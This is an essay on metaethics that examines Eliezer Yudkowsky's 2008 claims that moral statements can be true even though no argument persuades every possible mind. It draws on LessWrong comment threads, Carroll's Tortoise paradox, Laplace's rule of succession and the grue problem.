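# Can moral claims be true if no argument persuades every mind?

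## The two claims and the assumption that makes them seem to conflict

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. "Killing people is wrong" is a moral claim. "Killing people is wrong because God forbade it" adds a metaethical account of where the wrongness comes from. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over how much moral disagreement reveals about the nature of morality. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* cautiously reads the passage as an early argument against objective moral truths.

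Between June and August 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, wrote a series of posts about a more extreme kind of disagreement, one that could arise between human beings and any possible mind. His index *Metaethics* (2018) lists the posts. He wanted to know how to build a machine that does what is right, and he thought it was a mistake to hope that any sufficiently advanced machine would discover morality unaided. His philosophical position is separate from that project. It puzzled many readers because he defended two claims that they could not see how to reconcile.

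### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky made the claim about persuasion in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (June 2008). A universally compelling argument would be one that every possible mind accepts on hearing it. He held that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, "there exists at least one possible mind that doesn't buy it". He based this on how many different minds the laws of physics allow.

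Yudkowsky claimed that for every argument there is a mind that rejects it. This includes arguments about the colour of the sky, so the claim is not specific to ethics. It requires only one dissenting mind per argument, which need not be human or even exist. Yudkowsky allowed that some arguments might sway every neurologically intact human being, but said this would be philosophically very different from swaying every possible mind. The dissenter can also differ from one argument to the next, so the claim is weaker than "there is a mind that rejects every argument".

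Yudkowsky stated the claim about truth in full at the end of July 2008, in *The Meaning of Right*, where he set out his own theory. He proposed that when a person calls an act right, the word stands for a very long question that the person could never write out in full. It includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives, together with any arguments that would change the person's mind on hearing them. Such a question has an answer, which Yudkowsky compared to the remainder when a heap of 17 objects is divided by five. No physical label on the heap reads "2", but the remainder is 2, and anyone who gives another number is wrong. He also held that the answer does not change with the speaker's wishes. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might well do it, but it would still not be right.

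On this account, moral judgments are true or false, and some are true. In August he added that human morality is not arbitrary and that he was not a relativist of any kind.

Yudkowsky openly makes both claims in *The Meaning of Right*, so they do not reflect a change of mind. After explaining how a moral judgment can be true, he says he cannot offer moral arguments that would persuade every possible mind, including one that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. The wiki of LessWrong, the discussion forum that now hosts the posts, summarises both claims in one sentence, saying that moral thinking can be true or false but that not every possible mind would find the truths psychologically compelling.

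### The positions in dispute

Readers who tried to place this view reached for the standard vocabulary of metaethics, and much of the later quarrel turns on five terms.

Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences state something that can be true or false. For a cognitivist, "stealing is wrong" makes a claim, just as "the cat is brown" does. The best-known denial comes from the British philosopher A. J. Ayer. He thought that saying "stealing money is wrong" is closer to exclaiming "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval, and an exclamation is neither true nor false.

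Moral realism is cognitivism plus the view that some moral claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses the example of the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise. A realist takes this claim to report a fact about Nigel, and thinks that some such reports are correct. Many philosophers add that the truth of moral claims must not depend on anyone's attitudes, though whether this condition belongs in the definition is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the condition with a diamond, which consists of carbon whatever people think about it but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price. Realists who accept the condition think that wrongness, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on what people think.

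Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true only relative to the standard of some person, group or species. On this view, "Polygamy is wrong" might be true relative to one society and false relative to another, with no further question about whether it is simply true. This stock example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004).

Moral subjectivism is the view that someone's attitudes make moral claims true. In its simplest form, "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing"; more careful forms appeal to what the speaker would disapprove of if fully informed. Subjectivists are often relativists too, since attitudes vary from person to person, but someone can hold one view without the other. For example, a relativist who isn't a subjectivist might believe that different castes have different duties, and that this is a fact about the universe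 that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. It leaves open what would make the judgment true. If Anna says she ought to visit her mother but has no motivation to go, an internalist concludes that she is insincere or has not understood her own words. Externalists reply that Anna may mean what she said but be too depressed or too wicked to care.

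### The missing premise

A reader who thinks that Yudkowsky's claims conflict seems to reason as follows.

1. For every argument, some possible mind rejects it.
2. So for every argument that slavery is wrong, some possible mind rejects it.
3. So "slavery is wrong" is not objectively true. It is an opinion, or at most true relative to the minds that accept it.

Step 2 follows from step 1, because an argument about slavery is an argument. Step 3 does not follow from step 2. The premise describes how minds respond to arguments and the conclusion describes the standing of a claim about slavery, and nothing in the argument connects the two. A substitution makes the gap visible. Put "seven is a prime number" in place of "slavery is wrong", and step 2 remains true, since some possible mind will reject any proof that one cares to offer. Yet seven is prime, and its being prime is nobody's opinion.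 A pattern of reasoning that can lead from true premises to a false conclusion is invalid. (A determined reader might reply that arithmetic is opinion as well. That reply is consistent, but it gives up far more than morality.)

The two claims seem to conflict because of a linking premise, the assumption that an objectively true claim must be able to persuade some class of minds. People rarely state this premise, and its form depends on which minds count and what persuading them involves. In the table below, competent reasoners are minds that reliably draw true conclusions from evidence and logic, whatever their goals.

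| Version | If a moral claim is objectively true, then... | What the reader must still show |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | some argument for it would convince any mind at all | nothing beyond step 1 |
| (b) | some argument for it would convince any competent reasoner | that each argument for it leaves some competent reasoner unconvinced |
| (c) | it would move any competent reasoner to act | that it leaves some competent reasoner unmoved |

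Yudkowsky's June claim counts directly against moral truth only when combined with (a). The mind that rejects a given argument may be defective, and a defective mind is not a counterexample to (b) or (c).

### Why each version appeals

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* opens with the people who find (a) natural. Yudkowsky wrote that some people are untroubled by the thought that not every possible mind might agree with them, a number of them because they regard both "the sky is blue" and "murder is wrong" as personal opinions. Others cannot accept a disagreement that persists even in principle. Some of them fear that if there are people whom nothing could persuade that the sky is blue, then "the sky is blue" starts to look like one more arbitrary opinion.

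The fear depends on the assumption that if nothing could persuade a dissenter, the claim is mere opinion. The fearful person is sure that the sky's colour is not mere opinion, and so insists that persuasion must be possible. A reader who keeps the assumption but is convinced by Yudkowsky that persuasion sometimes fails concludes instead that the claim was opinion all along. The inference about slavery follows this second line of reasoning.

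Ordinary experience supports the conditional. When two friends disagree about a train time, they can usually find something that settles who is right. In *Changing Your Metaethics* (2008), Yudkowsky acknowledged a strong moral intuition of the same kind, that if our moral arguments are right, we ought to be able to explain them to people. He thought this might hold among humans, but observed that nobody can explain a moral argument to a rock. Version (a) extends the intuition from people to every possible mind. The extension is tempting if one pictures inside each mind, beneath its particular habits and wiring, a core of reasonableness that any valid argument can reach. A softer form of (a) would let the argument vary, so that each mind has some argument that would persuade it. Step 1 does not contradict this softer form, which would be refuted only by a mind that rejects the conclusion whatever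 the argument.

Version (b) excludes minds that cannot reason properly, and it has much more support among philosophers. If two people have the same evidence and neither has made a mistake, but they still disagree, their disagreement looks like a matter of taste. Wright (2021) writes in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* that one of the most important "folk" thoughts about subjects such as comedy is that their lack of objectivity shows in the possibility that one person accepts a claim and another rejects it without either making a mistake. On this view, if a subject is objective, someone in a lasting dispute about it must have made a mistake.

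Defenders of objective morality often accept something close to this assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral objectivism leads us to expect that moral disagreements can, at least in principle, be resolved rationally. The entry adds that objectivists are committed to a rational basis for overcoming most disagreements, but need not predict that people would actually agree. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, a 2023 University of Notre Dame dissertation, describes "convergentist" realists, who grant that a particular kind of moral disagreement would be a problem for realism but argue that known disagreements are not of that kind. These realists accept a premise linking moral truth to agreement, and they are relying on competent reasoners to agree.

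Other philosophers, such as Davis in *An Alternative to Relativism*, reject what he calls "the convergence assumption", the claim that deep moral disagreement is impossible. In his sense, a disagreement is deep if it would persist even if none of the parties had any cognitive shortcoming and all of them knew this about one another for certain. His position, "divergentism", combines three theses: moral beliefs can be true or false, the true ones are true in a nonrelative way, and deep disagreement about them is possible. Yudkowsky's pair of claims has a similar structure, but he spoke of all possible minds, while Davis speaks of faultless ones. Davis's combination is bolder, because the mind that rejects an argument in Yudkowsky's claim may simply be bad at reasoning.

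Version (c) requires action as well as assent. This would be absurd as a requirement on truths in general, because the fact that the sky is blue moves nobody to act. It is less absurd for moral claims, because they concern what to do. Someone who agrees that torture is wrong and then tortures someone seems to have missed the point of agreeing.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended a strong version of this thought in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), he held that anyone acquainted with an objective good would seek it, whatever else they desired, because the good would have "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". His model was Plato's Form of the Good. Mackie found nothing of the kind in the world and concluded that ordinary moral judgments are all false. His argument relies on (c) but not on Yudkowsky's June claim.

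Motivational internalism, the view that sincere moral belief always brings some motivation, is a second way to reach (c). If, as in (b), all competent reasoners would believe a true moral claim, then each of them would have some motivation to act on it. This is milder than Mackie's version, in which knowledge of the good overrides every contrary desire. Realists can reject both versions because, as the same encyclopedia entry points out, they need not think that moral facts would motivate everyone regardless of psychological makeup.

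Yudkowsky's wording does not settle which version his June claim bears on. A mind that "doesn't buy" an argument has presumably failed to believe something, and in the June post he writes of a mind giving or withholding assent. By late July he describes the paperclip maximiser as a mind that a moral argument would not *move*. That could mean that it thinks the argument is mistaken, or that it accepts the argument and keeps making paperclips anyway. The difference matters because a mind that accepts the argument is not a counterexample to (b).

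### What each case tests

A mind designed to refuse every argument is the purest test of (a), because it withholds belief and gives us no other reason to take its dissent seriously. Minds that reject logic, or that never learn from experience, test whether a defender of (a) can limit the damage to ethics or must accept it in arithmetic and science too. The Pebblesorters, an imaginary species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, raise the question of whether capable reasoners who live by another standard disagree with human beings about morality at all, as (b) assumes. A paperclip maximiser that accepts every human judgment about right and wrong, but is unmoved by any of them, separates (b) from (c). The possibility that people would still disagree after full reflection challenges the claim about truth itself, because Yudkowsky tied the meaning of "right" to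 what a speaker would accept after hearing all the arguments.

The remaining cases come from actual readers. In 2010, they argued over aliens who eat their own children and think this is good. That dispute tests whether the charge of relativism depends on a linking premise or on something else in the theory. In a 2013 thread, readers gave Yudkowsky's view several incompatible labels, which tests how much of the disagreement was about his position and how much was about the word "realism".

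## A mind built to reject every argument

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky gave two separate reasons to think that every argument leaves some possible mind unconvinced. He first counted possible minds, then described how to build a mind that dissents. The counting argument is much weaker, and finding its flaw does not answer the second argument.

### Counting minds

Yudkowsky considered only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits (0s and 1s) or less. There are about 2 to the trillionth power such specifications, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. A claim that all of these minds have some property is false if even one lacks it, so in Yudkowsky's phrase it has two to the trillionth chances to be false. A claim that at least one mind has the property has just as many chances to be true. "Every mind accepts this argument" is a claim about all of them, and Yudkowsky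 inferred, with a cautious "would seem", that it is false for every argument.

A little probability theory shows when this reasoning works. Suppose there are N minds, that each accepts the argument with probability p, and that whether one accepts it is independent of whether the others do. Then

P(all N minds accept) = p^N

If p = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the chance that every mind accepts the argument is about 1 in 23,000. If N is 2 to the trillionth power, the chance is practically zero unless p is within about 1/N of 1. So even if each mind were overwhelmingly likely to accept the argument, some mind would almost certainly refuse.

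The calculation fails without independence. If acceptance depends on a feature that either all minds share or none do, the probability that they all accept is p, however large N is. Someone who gives even odds that minds share the feature should also give even odds that they all accept the argument, rather than one half raised to the power N. An extreme example is the property "specifiable in a trillion bits or less". Every mind under discussion has it, because Yudkowsky used it to pick them out, so this generalisation over 2 to the trillionth minds has no chance of being false. Similarly, a huge number of minds need not make it likely that at least one has a given property. None of the 2 to the trillionth candidates has correctly worked out that seven is not prime, because seven is prime.

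Yudkowsky could not have meant that the count defeats every generalisation about minds, because in the same post he himself generalises that a mind is a causal, lawful, physical system. He introduced the count by recalling his advice of the day before to resist the temptation to generalise over all possible minds. The advice is sensible, but using it to prove that no argument persuades everyone assumes that minds vary in the relevant respect, which a believer in universally persuasive arguments denies.

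A reader whose account has since been deleted raised a version of this complaint in *Open Thread, May 1-14, 2013* (2013), a LessWrong page for remarks too minor to need their own post. The objector began with a bolder charge, that the counting argument refutes itself. Its main premise was that any universal generalisation over minds is very unlikely to be true, and this seemed to be a universal generalisation over minds. A commenter, Qiaochu_Yuan, pointed out that the premise generalises over arguments instead. Another, Nisan, suggested a clearer wording, that most properties are not shared by all minds. The objector agreed that this version does not refute itself.

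The second attempt was better. On Nisan's wording, the reasoning passes from a claim about most properties to a conclusion about one in particular, and the objector compared it to this:

1. Most prime numbers are odd.
2. 2 is a prime number.
3. So 2 is odd.

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The comparison is good because the odds look so impressive. Of the first million primes, 999,999 are odd, but someone who knows that the number in question is 2 has no reason to doubt that it is even. In the same way, the objector said, someone who believes that a particular argument is universally compelling did not pick that argument at random.

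Nisan largely conceded the point. A property chosen at random probably does not hold of every mind, just as a prime chosen at random is probably odd, but further information can overturn either expectation. The counting argument therefore creates a presumption against believing, without a good reason, that one has a universally compelling argument, but it does not show that none exists. That seems right, and it leaves the counting argument with little force against its intended targets, since anyone who claims to have a universally compelling argument presumably thinks they have a good reason. The objector remarked that a believer would never grant that a given mind has something like a 50% chance of accepting the argument, but a believer would not be much happier with 99%. Believers think accepting the argument is part of what being a mind involves, so minds do not accept or reject it independently,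 like tossed coins.

### Flipping the output

Yudkowsky's other argument doesn't use probabilities. He observes that any thought, belief or decision has to happen in some physical system. If one system responds to an argument in one way, it should be possible to specify another, equally lawful system that responds differently.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with a transistor that outputs +3 volts at the moment when the mind assents to a persuasive argument. A near-copy of this mind has a tiny trapdoor under the transistor. At the same moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which indicates non-assent. He breaks no law of nature, because the builders put him there. Anyone who thinks the argument must also convince the second mind has to suppose that something will stop the grey man, but the builders included nothing that would. Yudkowsky pictures that something as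 a little blue woman who climbs out of nowhere and strangles the grey man because the argument is so compelling.

Without the little people, the reasoning is as follows.

1. Take any argument and any mind. If the mind rejects the argument, the argument has a dissenter.
2. If the mind accepts it, then some physical event in the mind makes the difference between accepting and rejecting.
3. Build a second mind that is like the original except for a component that reverses this event.
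4. The second mind rejects the argument. So the argument has a dissenter in either case.

However much existing minds have in common, the builder can take one and add a part that makes it an exception, so it does not matter whether those minds are independent of one another.

Falenas108, one of two commenters in the 2013 thread who found a shorter argument, proposed a simple mind that automatically rejects any argument. Unlike the grey man, who blocks one argument at a time, this mind blocks them all, so it also refutes the weaker form of premise (a), which allows the persuasive argument to vary from mind to mind. Nisan told the objector to answer a very simple refutation elsewhere in the thread, almost certainly this one.

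OrphanWilde described two minds. The first, A, uses some function T to determine what is true. The second, B, emulates A and concludes the opposite of whatever T returns. B accepts whatever A rejects, so it does not reject every argument, but no argument can bring both minds to the same conclusion. OrphanWilde called this "utterly pedantic", which understates its value, because it shows with only two minds what Yudkowsky had tried to show with 2 to the trillionth, that no argument persuades every mind.

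The objector liked OrphanWilde's pair but thought a believer would call it question-begging, since the believer denies that a mind like B is possible. Another commenter, DaFranker, replied that the question is open only while "mind" and "argument" stay vague, and gave the example of a mind that only prints the number 3. No input will get it to condemn the tube-feeding of chickens. The objector answered that something unable to process arguments is not reasonably called a mind. This is fair about the printing program, and perhaps about falenas108's mind, which may do little more than answer "no". It is less convincing about the mind with the trapdoor, which follows every step of the argument just as the original does and differs only at the end.

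The grey man may not be part of the mind at all. One of the first commenters in 2008 imagined an upload, a copy of a person's mind running on a computer, attached to a small voice-recognition device. Whenever somebody asks "is the sky blue", the device resets the upload to the state it was once in after hearing "is the sky green". The commenter would call the upload a mind and the device something external to it. If that is right, the grey man also seems external, and he falsified the report of a mind that did assent. OrphanWilde's B may likewise agree more than it appears to. If B calls false exactly what A calls true, and otherwise deals with the world as competently as A does, a sensible translator would conclude that "false" is B's word for true.

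We can answer this objection by supposing that the reversal happens early enough that the mind's memory, later inferences and choices all treat the conclusion as unproved. The grey man then has no assent to misreport. Anyone who insists that the mind is still convinced must place that conviction in a part of it that no alteration can reach.

### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thought that many people imagine such a part, which he called the ghost in the machine. He traced this idea to the habit of picturing a programmer as someone who gives instructions to a servant. A servant can decide that the instructions are unreasonable and refuse to follow them. If a mind contained such a ghost, the right argument could persuade the ghost to override the mind's code.

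Yudkowsky replied that there is nobody inside to receive the instructions, because "the code is the AI". A designer can write a program that reviews its own code and rejects parts of it, but more code does the reviewing, in whatever way the designer arranged. In a brain, neurons likewise do the reviewing. He also said that stripping away all of a mind's assumptions leaves a rock, not an impartial judge.

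An exchange in the comments tested the diagnosis. A reader called Roko suggested giving a machine a great deal of information about what people think is right and wrong, and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the machine would be running as it judged, and where that code came from. Roko answered that some code would of course be running, but that if people already knew which code it was, the machine would not be more intelligent than they are. This answer is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on a ghost in the machine. If there are moral truths, a machine could reach them by ordinary lawful steps. But Roko gave no reason why a machine with different code would have to reach them too.

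Yudkowsky wrote that compulsion "is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them. Sugar dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, and that is not a defect in the sugar. Similarly, an argument may convince one mind and not another. But whether its premises are true, and whether its conclusion follows from them, can be settled without mentioning an audience. An argument can therefore meet both conditions and still fail to convince a mind built to reject it.

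Premise (a), that an objective truth must be able to convince any mind at all, fails because a builder can install a grey man against any claim, including the claim that seven is prime. If the premise applies outside ethics, it also rules itself out as an objective truth, since there are minds that nobody could persuade of it. A defender might restrict it to moral claims, but would then need a reason to hold ethics to a standard that arithmetic fails, and the flipped mind does not provide one. Yudkowsky concluded that validity, justification "or even objectivity" cannot rest on an argument that compels every physically possible mind. He was telling readers to look for objectivity elsewhere, not to conclude that it doesn't exist.

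### Did anybody hold the refuted view?

A commenter in 2008 asked who had ever believed in an argument that would convince every mind, since irrational minds are possible and "we come across them every day". The commenter thought the position worth attacking was that some arguments would compel any *sufficiently rational* mind. Someone replied that few people would explicitly say their arguments should convince everyone, but that most behave and present their arguments as though they would.

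The reply has some merit, because it explains why readers could find Yudkowsky's conclusion disturbing even though hardly any of them would have explicitly endorsed (a). But it is weak evidence that people hold (a). Someone who argues passionately in a meeting expects to persuade the people in the room, and has formed no expectation about minds built to reject every argument.

Yudkowsky said that the novelist John C. Wright had spent tens of pages of a science fiction trilogy on a universal morality that must persuade any artificial intelligence, and he included himself, as of 1996, among those who had hoped that an AI left free would find its own way to virtue. But he described the full version of this hope as a belief in commands that "no sufficiently advanced mind can disobey", and "sufficiently advanced" is the kind of qualification that the straw-man objection calls for. A commenter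 named James Andrix then said that he came close to believing this, but he qualified it too. He thought that any AI that was rational, sufficiently intelligent and without other goals would adopt his own great moral principle. So these people seem to have held something closer to (b), the claim about competent reasoners, and the objection is largely correct. In 2013 Nisan agreed that Yudkowsky's argument is trivial if "compelling" means persuasive, and suggested that this may be why Yudkowsky had spent so few words on it.

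A builder might try to refute (b) as well by installing a grey man in a rational mind. A commenter called prase thought that people who can make an AI that says "murder is wrong" can surely make one that says the contrary and is no less intelligent. Roko disagreed, arguing that ethics is a way of organising a group of agents so that the group performs well, and that an AI which killed people at random would lose the benefit of having them around. Showing that such an AI can be built would not settle their disagreement. The grey man could climb out only when the conclusion is a moral one, and leave physics and arithmetic alone. If evidence and logic lead to moral truths, this mind reasons badly in one area, and a defender of (b) can refuse to call it a competent reasoner. If they don't, the mind has made no error of reasoning. So we need to know whether good reasoning leads to morality before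 we can say whether the mind is a counterexample.

Phil Goetz, agreeing with an earlier commenter, Mike Vassar, also objected that Yudkowsky was using "mind" to mean something like any computable function, when it should mean a program that lets an agent accomplish goals in the real world. The world limits which of those programs can exist, and limits them further if they have to look after themselves or compete for resources. Goetz thought that sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than humans do. He gave no evidence for this, and even if he is right, those AIs might all ignore morality. But his objection shows how much the result depends on what counts as a mind.

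DSherron made that dependence explicit in the *Open Thread, May 1-14, 2013* discussion. Which arguments count as universally compelling depends on where a person draws the line between two extremes. If an argument must persuade even a tape recorder that shouts "2 + 2 = 5!" for eternity, no argument passes. If it must persuade only one's own brain, whatever one already finds convincing passes. A defender of (b) therefore cannot define a rational mind as one that accepts good moral arguments, because that would settle the question by definition. Defining a competent reasoner by evidence and logic alone at least leaves open whether such a reasoner would reach moral conclusions.

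### Persuasion and commitment

The 2013 objector had a different claim in mind, which comes from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. Most instructions depend on what a person wants, as in "If you want to catch the train, leave now." Kant held that one instruction, which he called the categorical imperative, does not. In its best-known form, it tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. According to the objector, a Kantian thinks that everyone is rationally committed to this law, "whether we know or admit this or not". This is not a prediction that all minds, or even all rational minds, will be persuaded when they hear the case for it.

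People are often committed to conclusions they have not been persuaded of. Someone who believes that all whales are mammals, and that the animal in the bay is a whale, is committed to its being a mammal, even if they have never put the two beliefs together or angrily deny the conclusion. The grey man can prevent persuasion, which is an event in someone's head, but he cannot prevent a conclusion from following from what the mind believes.

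DSherron told the objector to "taboo" the disputed words, a LessWrong practice of restating a claim without them, because explaining "compelling" in terms of "committed" left the same problem unsolved. The only sensible reading DSherron could find was that a mind is committed to whatever it would believe on reflection if it had accurate information and were much more intelligent. On that reading, universal commitment across all possible minds is plainly false. Nisan also asked for a usable definition of "committed", doubted that an interesting one existed, and said that those who wanted to use the word should provide one.

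The objector answered that a mind is committed to whatever is deductively provable from its beliefs, so an argument is universally compelling if no mind can reject its conclusion without contradicting itself. This definition is precise enough to work with, and it makes the Kantian claim look very demanding. Suppose that the moral law is not a truth of logic. Then a mind could deny it without contradicting itself, as long as its other beliefs were consistent with that denial, and the moral law would not follow from anything it believed. DSherron described more or less this mind, one that starts out sure that the argument is wrong and will give up any belief that conflicts with that.

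The objector saw what it would take to exclude it. There would have to be some beliefs that a mind holds, or is committed to, "just in virtue of being a mind", and the objector was willing to say that there are. Kant's own claim, the objector added, covers only minds capable of action, which are the ones to which morality applies. That narrows the search to something that every agent must believe in order to act at all and from which a moral law follows. Kantians have been looking for it for a long time, and nobody in the thread produced it. (DSherron's further complaint, that he had no incentive to obey the categorical imperative, is about motivation and would be beside the point even if they had.)

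The Kantian claim is therefore unproved, but a mind built to reject every argument doesn't refute it. A mind can be committed to a conclusion even if one of its components stops it from drawing that conclusion. A critic of the Kantian claim, or of (b), needs an example of a mind that rejects the conclusion even though no component stops it from drawing it.

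## Minds that reject logic or never learn from experience

The mind with a trapdoor rejects a good argument because its builders sabotaged it. Other minds would reject good arguments even while working as intended, because they lack a rule of reasoning that people take for granted or follow a different one. These minds are the examples in the parity argument, which answers readers who think Yudkowsky's two claims conflict. Mathematics and science also lack universally compelling arguments, yet hardly anyone concludes that the age of the Earth is a matter of opinion. So the lack of universally compelling arguments cannot by itself show that morality is a matter of opinion.

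### The Tortoise and the triangle

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), described a character who accepts the premises of a proof and will not draw the conclusion. Carroll was a mathematician as well as the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the proof comes from Euclid. Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back with a notebook. At the Tortoise's request he writes down, in effect:

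- (A) Two things that are both equal to a third thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are both equal to a third thing.
- (Z) These two sides of the triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise asks whether there might be a reader who accepts A and B but does not accept a further statement:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

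Achilles agrees that there might be such a reader, and says that reader had better give up Euclid and take to football. The Tortoise then offers to play this reader, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force the Tortoise to accept Z.

Achilles asks it to accept C. It does so willingly, once he has written C in the notebook. Now, he says, it must accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is yet another statement, which somebody might fail to see:

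- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D too but still does not accept Z. Achilles says that logic will force it to, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down as well, as E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and expects several million more.

The Tortoise accepts every statement Achilles writes down but never infers the conclusion, Z, from them. According to Epoché Magazine's *What's Wrong with Lewis Carroll's Tortoise*, the real problem is that even someone who grants the extra premise can still refuse to accept the conclusion.

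Achilles made his mistake early, when he agreed that a reader who does not accept C is not yet "under any logical necessity" to accept Z. If A and B are true, then Z is true, whether or not the reader accepts C. In the 2013 objector's sense of "committed", the Tortoise is committed to Z from the start. It has no grey man in its head to block the inference, but it is still reasoning badly.

The Tortoise also relies on logic more than it appears to. When it says of E, "Until I've granted that, of course I needn't grant Z", it combines a conditional (if I haven't granted E, I needn't grant Z) with a fact (I haven't granted E) to conclude that it needn't grant Z. This is modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q. It is the same form of inference that the Tortoise refuses to accept from Achilles, and a creature that never used it could not have taken the Tortoise's part in the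 conversation.

### Statements and steps

Yudkowsky took up the dialogue in *Created Already In Motion* (July 2008). He used the word "dynamic" for what Achilles could not supply, which is something a mind does rather than a statement it stores. A mind with the relevant dynamic adds Y to its beliefs whenever it believes X and believes that if X then Y. Achilles kept adding statements, but the Tortoise needed to draw the inference. A rock has no such dynamic, so no argument can persuade it, and Yudkowsky concluded that a mind has to be "created already in motion".

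A commenter named Ari thought that the regress would start again, because the Tortoise could ask for a second dynamic that tells it to run the first, then a third, and so on. Yudkowsky answered that dynamics do things and do not say things. This seems right, because the Tortoise's trick requires a new statement to accept or decline at each stage, and a mind that just draws the conclusion does not offer one. But while the answer explains how minds reason, it does not give the Tortoise a reason to start. On Yudkowsky's view, no such reason could affect a mind that completely lacked the dynamic.

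He then applied the same thought to action, using the invented word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the child off is fuzzle, and also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It can infer that pulling the child off is fuzzle and still do nothing, unless it is built to send whatever it labels fuzzle to the part that controls its movements. Adding the belief that acting on fuzzle things is itself fuzzle would not help, for the same reason that C did not help Achilles. A proof that minds which act on such labels are more fuzzle than minds which don't would not help either, unless the mind were already disposed to rewrite itself in whatever way it believed to be more fuzzle.

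One reader objected that "fuzzle", as described, only means "chosen", since a mind sends everything it decides to do, moral or not, to its action system. The objection is fair. The example supports Yudkowsky's point that no belief produces action in every possible mind, but it doesn't settle whether a mind could believe something is *right* without any tendency to act on it. Motivational internalists and externalists disagree about that.

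### Drawing balls from a barrel

A scientist needs more than deductive logic. Suppose that somebody has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Logic alone does not say what colour to expect next. A mind has to bring some expectations with it, and statisticians represent these as a prior, an assignment of probabilities to the possible runs of observations before any of them has happened. Once some balls are out, the mind works out its new expectation by a formula that is the same for every prior:

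P(next ball is red, given the run so far) = P(the run so far, then red) / P(the run so far)

In *Inductive Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky described three priors that lead to three different reactions when somebody draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel of 12 without putting them back.

The first mind thinks that whoever filled the barrel gave each ball the same chance p of being red, and it begins with no idea what p is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. To find the probability of a particular run with r red balls and w white ones, it averages p^r × (1 − p)^w over all values of p, which gives r! × w! / (r + w + 1)!. For the run so far this is 4! × 1! / 6!, or 1/30. For the same run followed by another red ball it is 5! × 1! / 7!, or 1/42. Dividing the second by the first gives 30/42, which is 5/7. The general result is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the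 French mathematician:

P(next ball is red) = (r + 1) / (r + w + 2)

After seeing four red and one white, the mind gives the next one a probability of (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7 of being red, which is above one half because it has seen mostly red.

The second mind is certain that the barrel began with six red balls and six white ones. After seeing four red balls and one white ball drawn, it concludes that two of the remaining seven are red, so it gives red a probability of 2/7 and expects the next ball to be white.

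The third mind is certain that each ball was independently red with probability 1/4. In Yudkowsky's version, a monkey tosses the balls in, choosing red a quarter of the time. Adding a red ball to any run multiplies the run's probability by 1/4, so the formula always returns 1/4. With a bigger barrel, this mind could see a million red balls in a row and still give the next one a probability of 1/4.

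The table adds a fourth mind, which applies Laplace's rule and swaps the colours in the result. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007) wrote a short program that does this.

| Mind | Chance of red before any draw | After 4 red and 1 white | After 6 red and no white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 5/7 | 7/8 |
| Certain of 6 red and 6 white | 1/2 | 2/7 | 0 |
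| Certain that each ball was red with probability 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Reverses Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 2/7 | 1/8 |

A mind that is certain there are six red balls and six of another color is not strange if it has good grounds for its certainty. A card player who has seen three aces go by is likewise right to expect fewer aces. But if a seventh red ball appears, the mind has seen something to which it gave a probability of zero. The formula for updating its beliefs then requires dividing by zero, so it gives no answer.

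The mind that reverses Laplace's rule is much odder, because it reasons like this about everything. The more often something has happened, the less the mind expects it to happen again. Yudkowsky imagined asking such creatures why they keep using a method that never works, and being told "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their own standards this is a good answer, since a long record of failure should lead them to expect success.

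It is also hard to say what mistake they have made. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth 2026) shows how someone might arrive at the same prior by a respectable method. Suppose we are going to look at two emeralds, each of which is either green or blue. We don't know how many are green, so we treat "both", "one" and "neither" as equally likely. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green is then 2/3, which agrees with Laplace's rule. Now call an emerald "grue" if we look at it first and it is green, or look at it second and it is blue. We don't know how many are grue either, so we could instead treat "both", "one" and "neither" as equally likely for grue. After one green emerald, the probability that the second is green would then be only 1/3, which reverses Laplace's rule.

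Neth considers the reply that, in random sampling, an emerald's colour is independent of when someone observes it. With three or more emeralds, that assumption rules out treating green and grue alike. But someone who naturally thinks in terms of grue may not share the assumption, and Neth writes that on a subjectivist view of probability there is no objective reason to favour either side.

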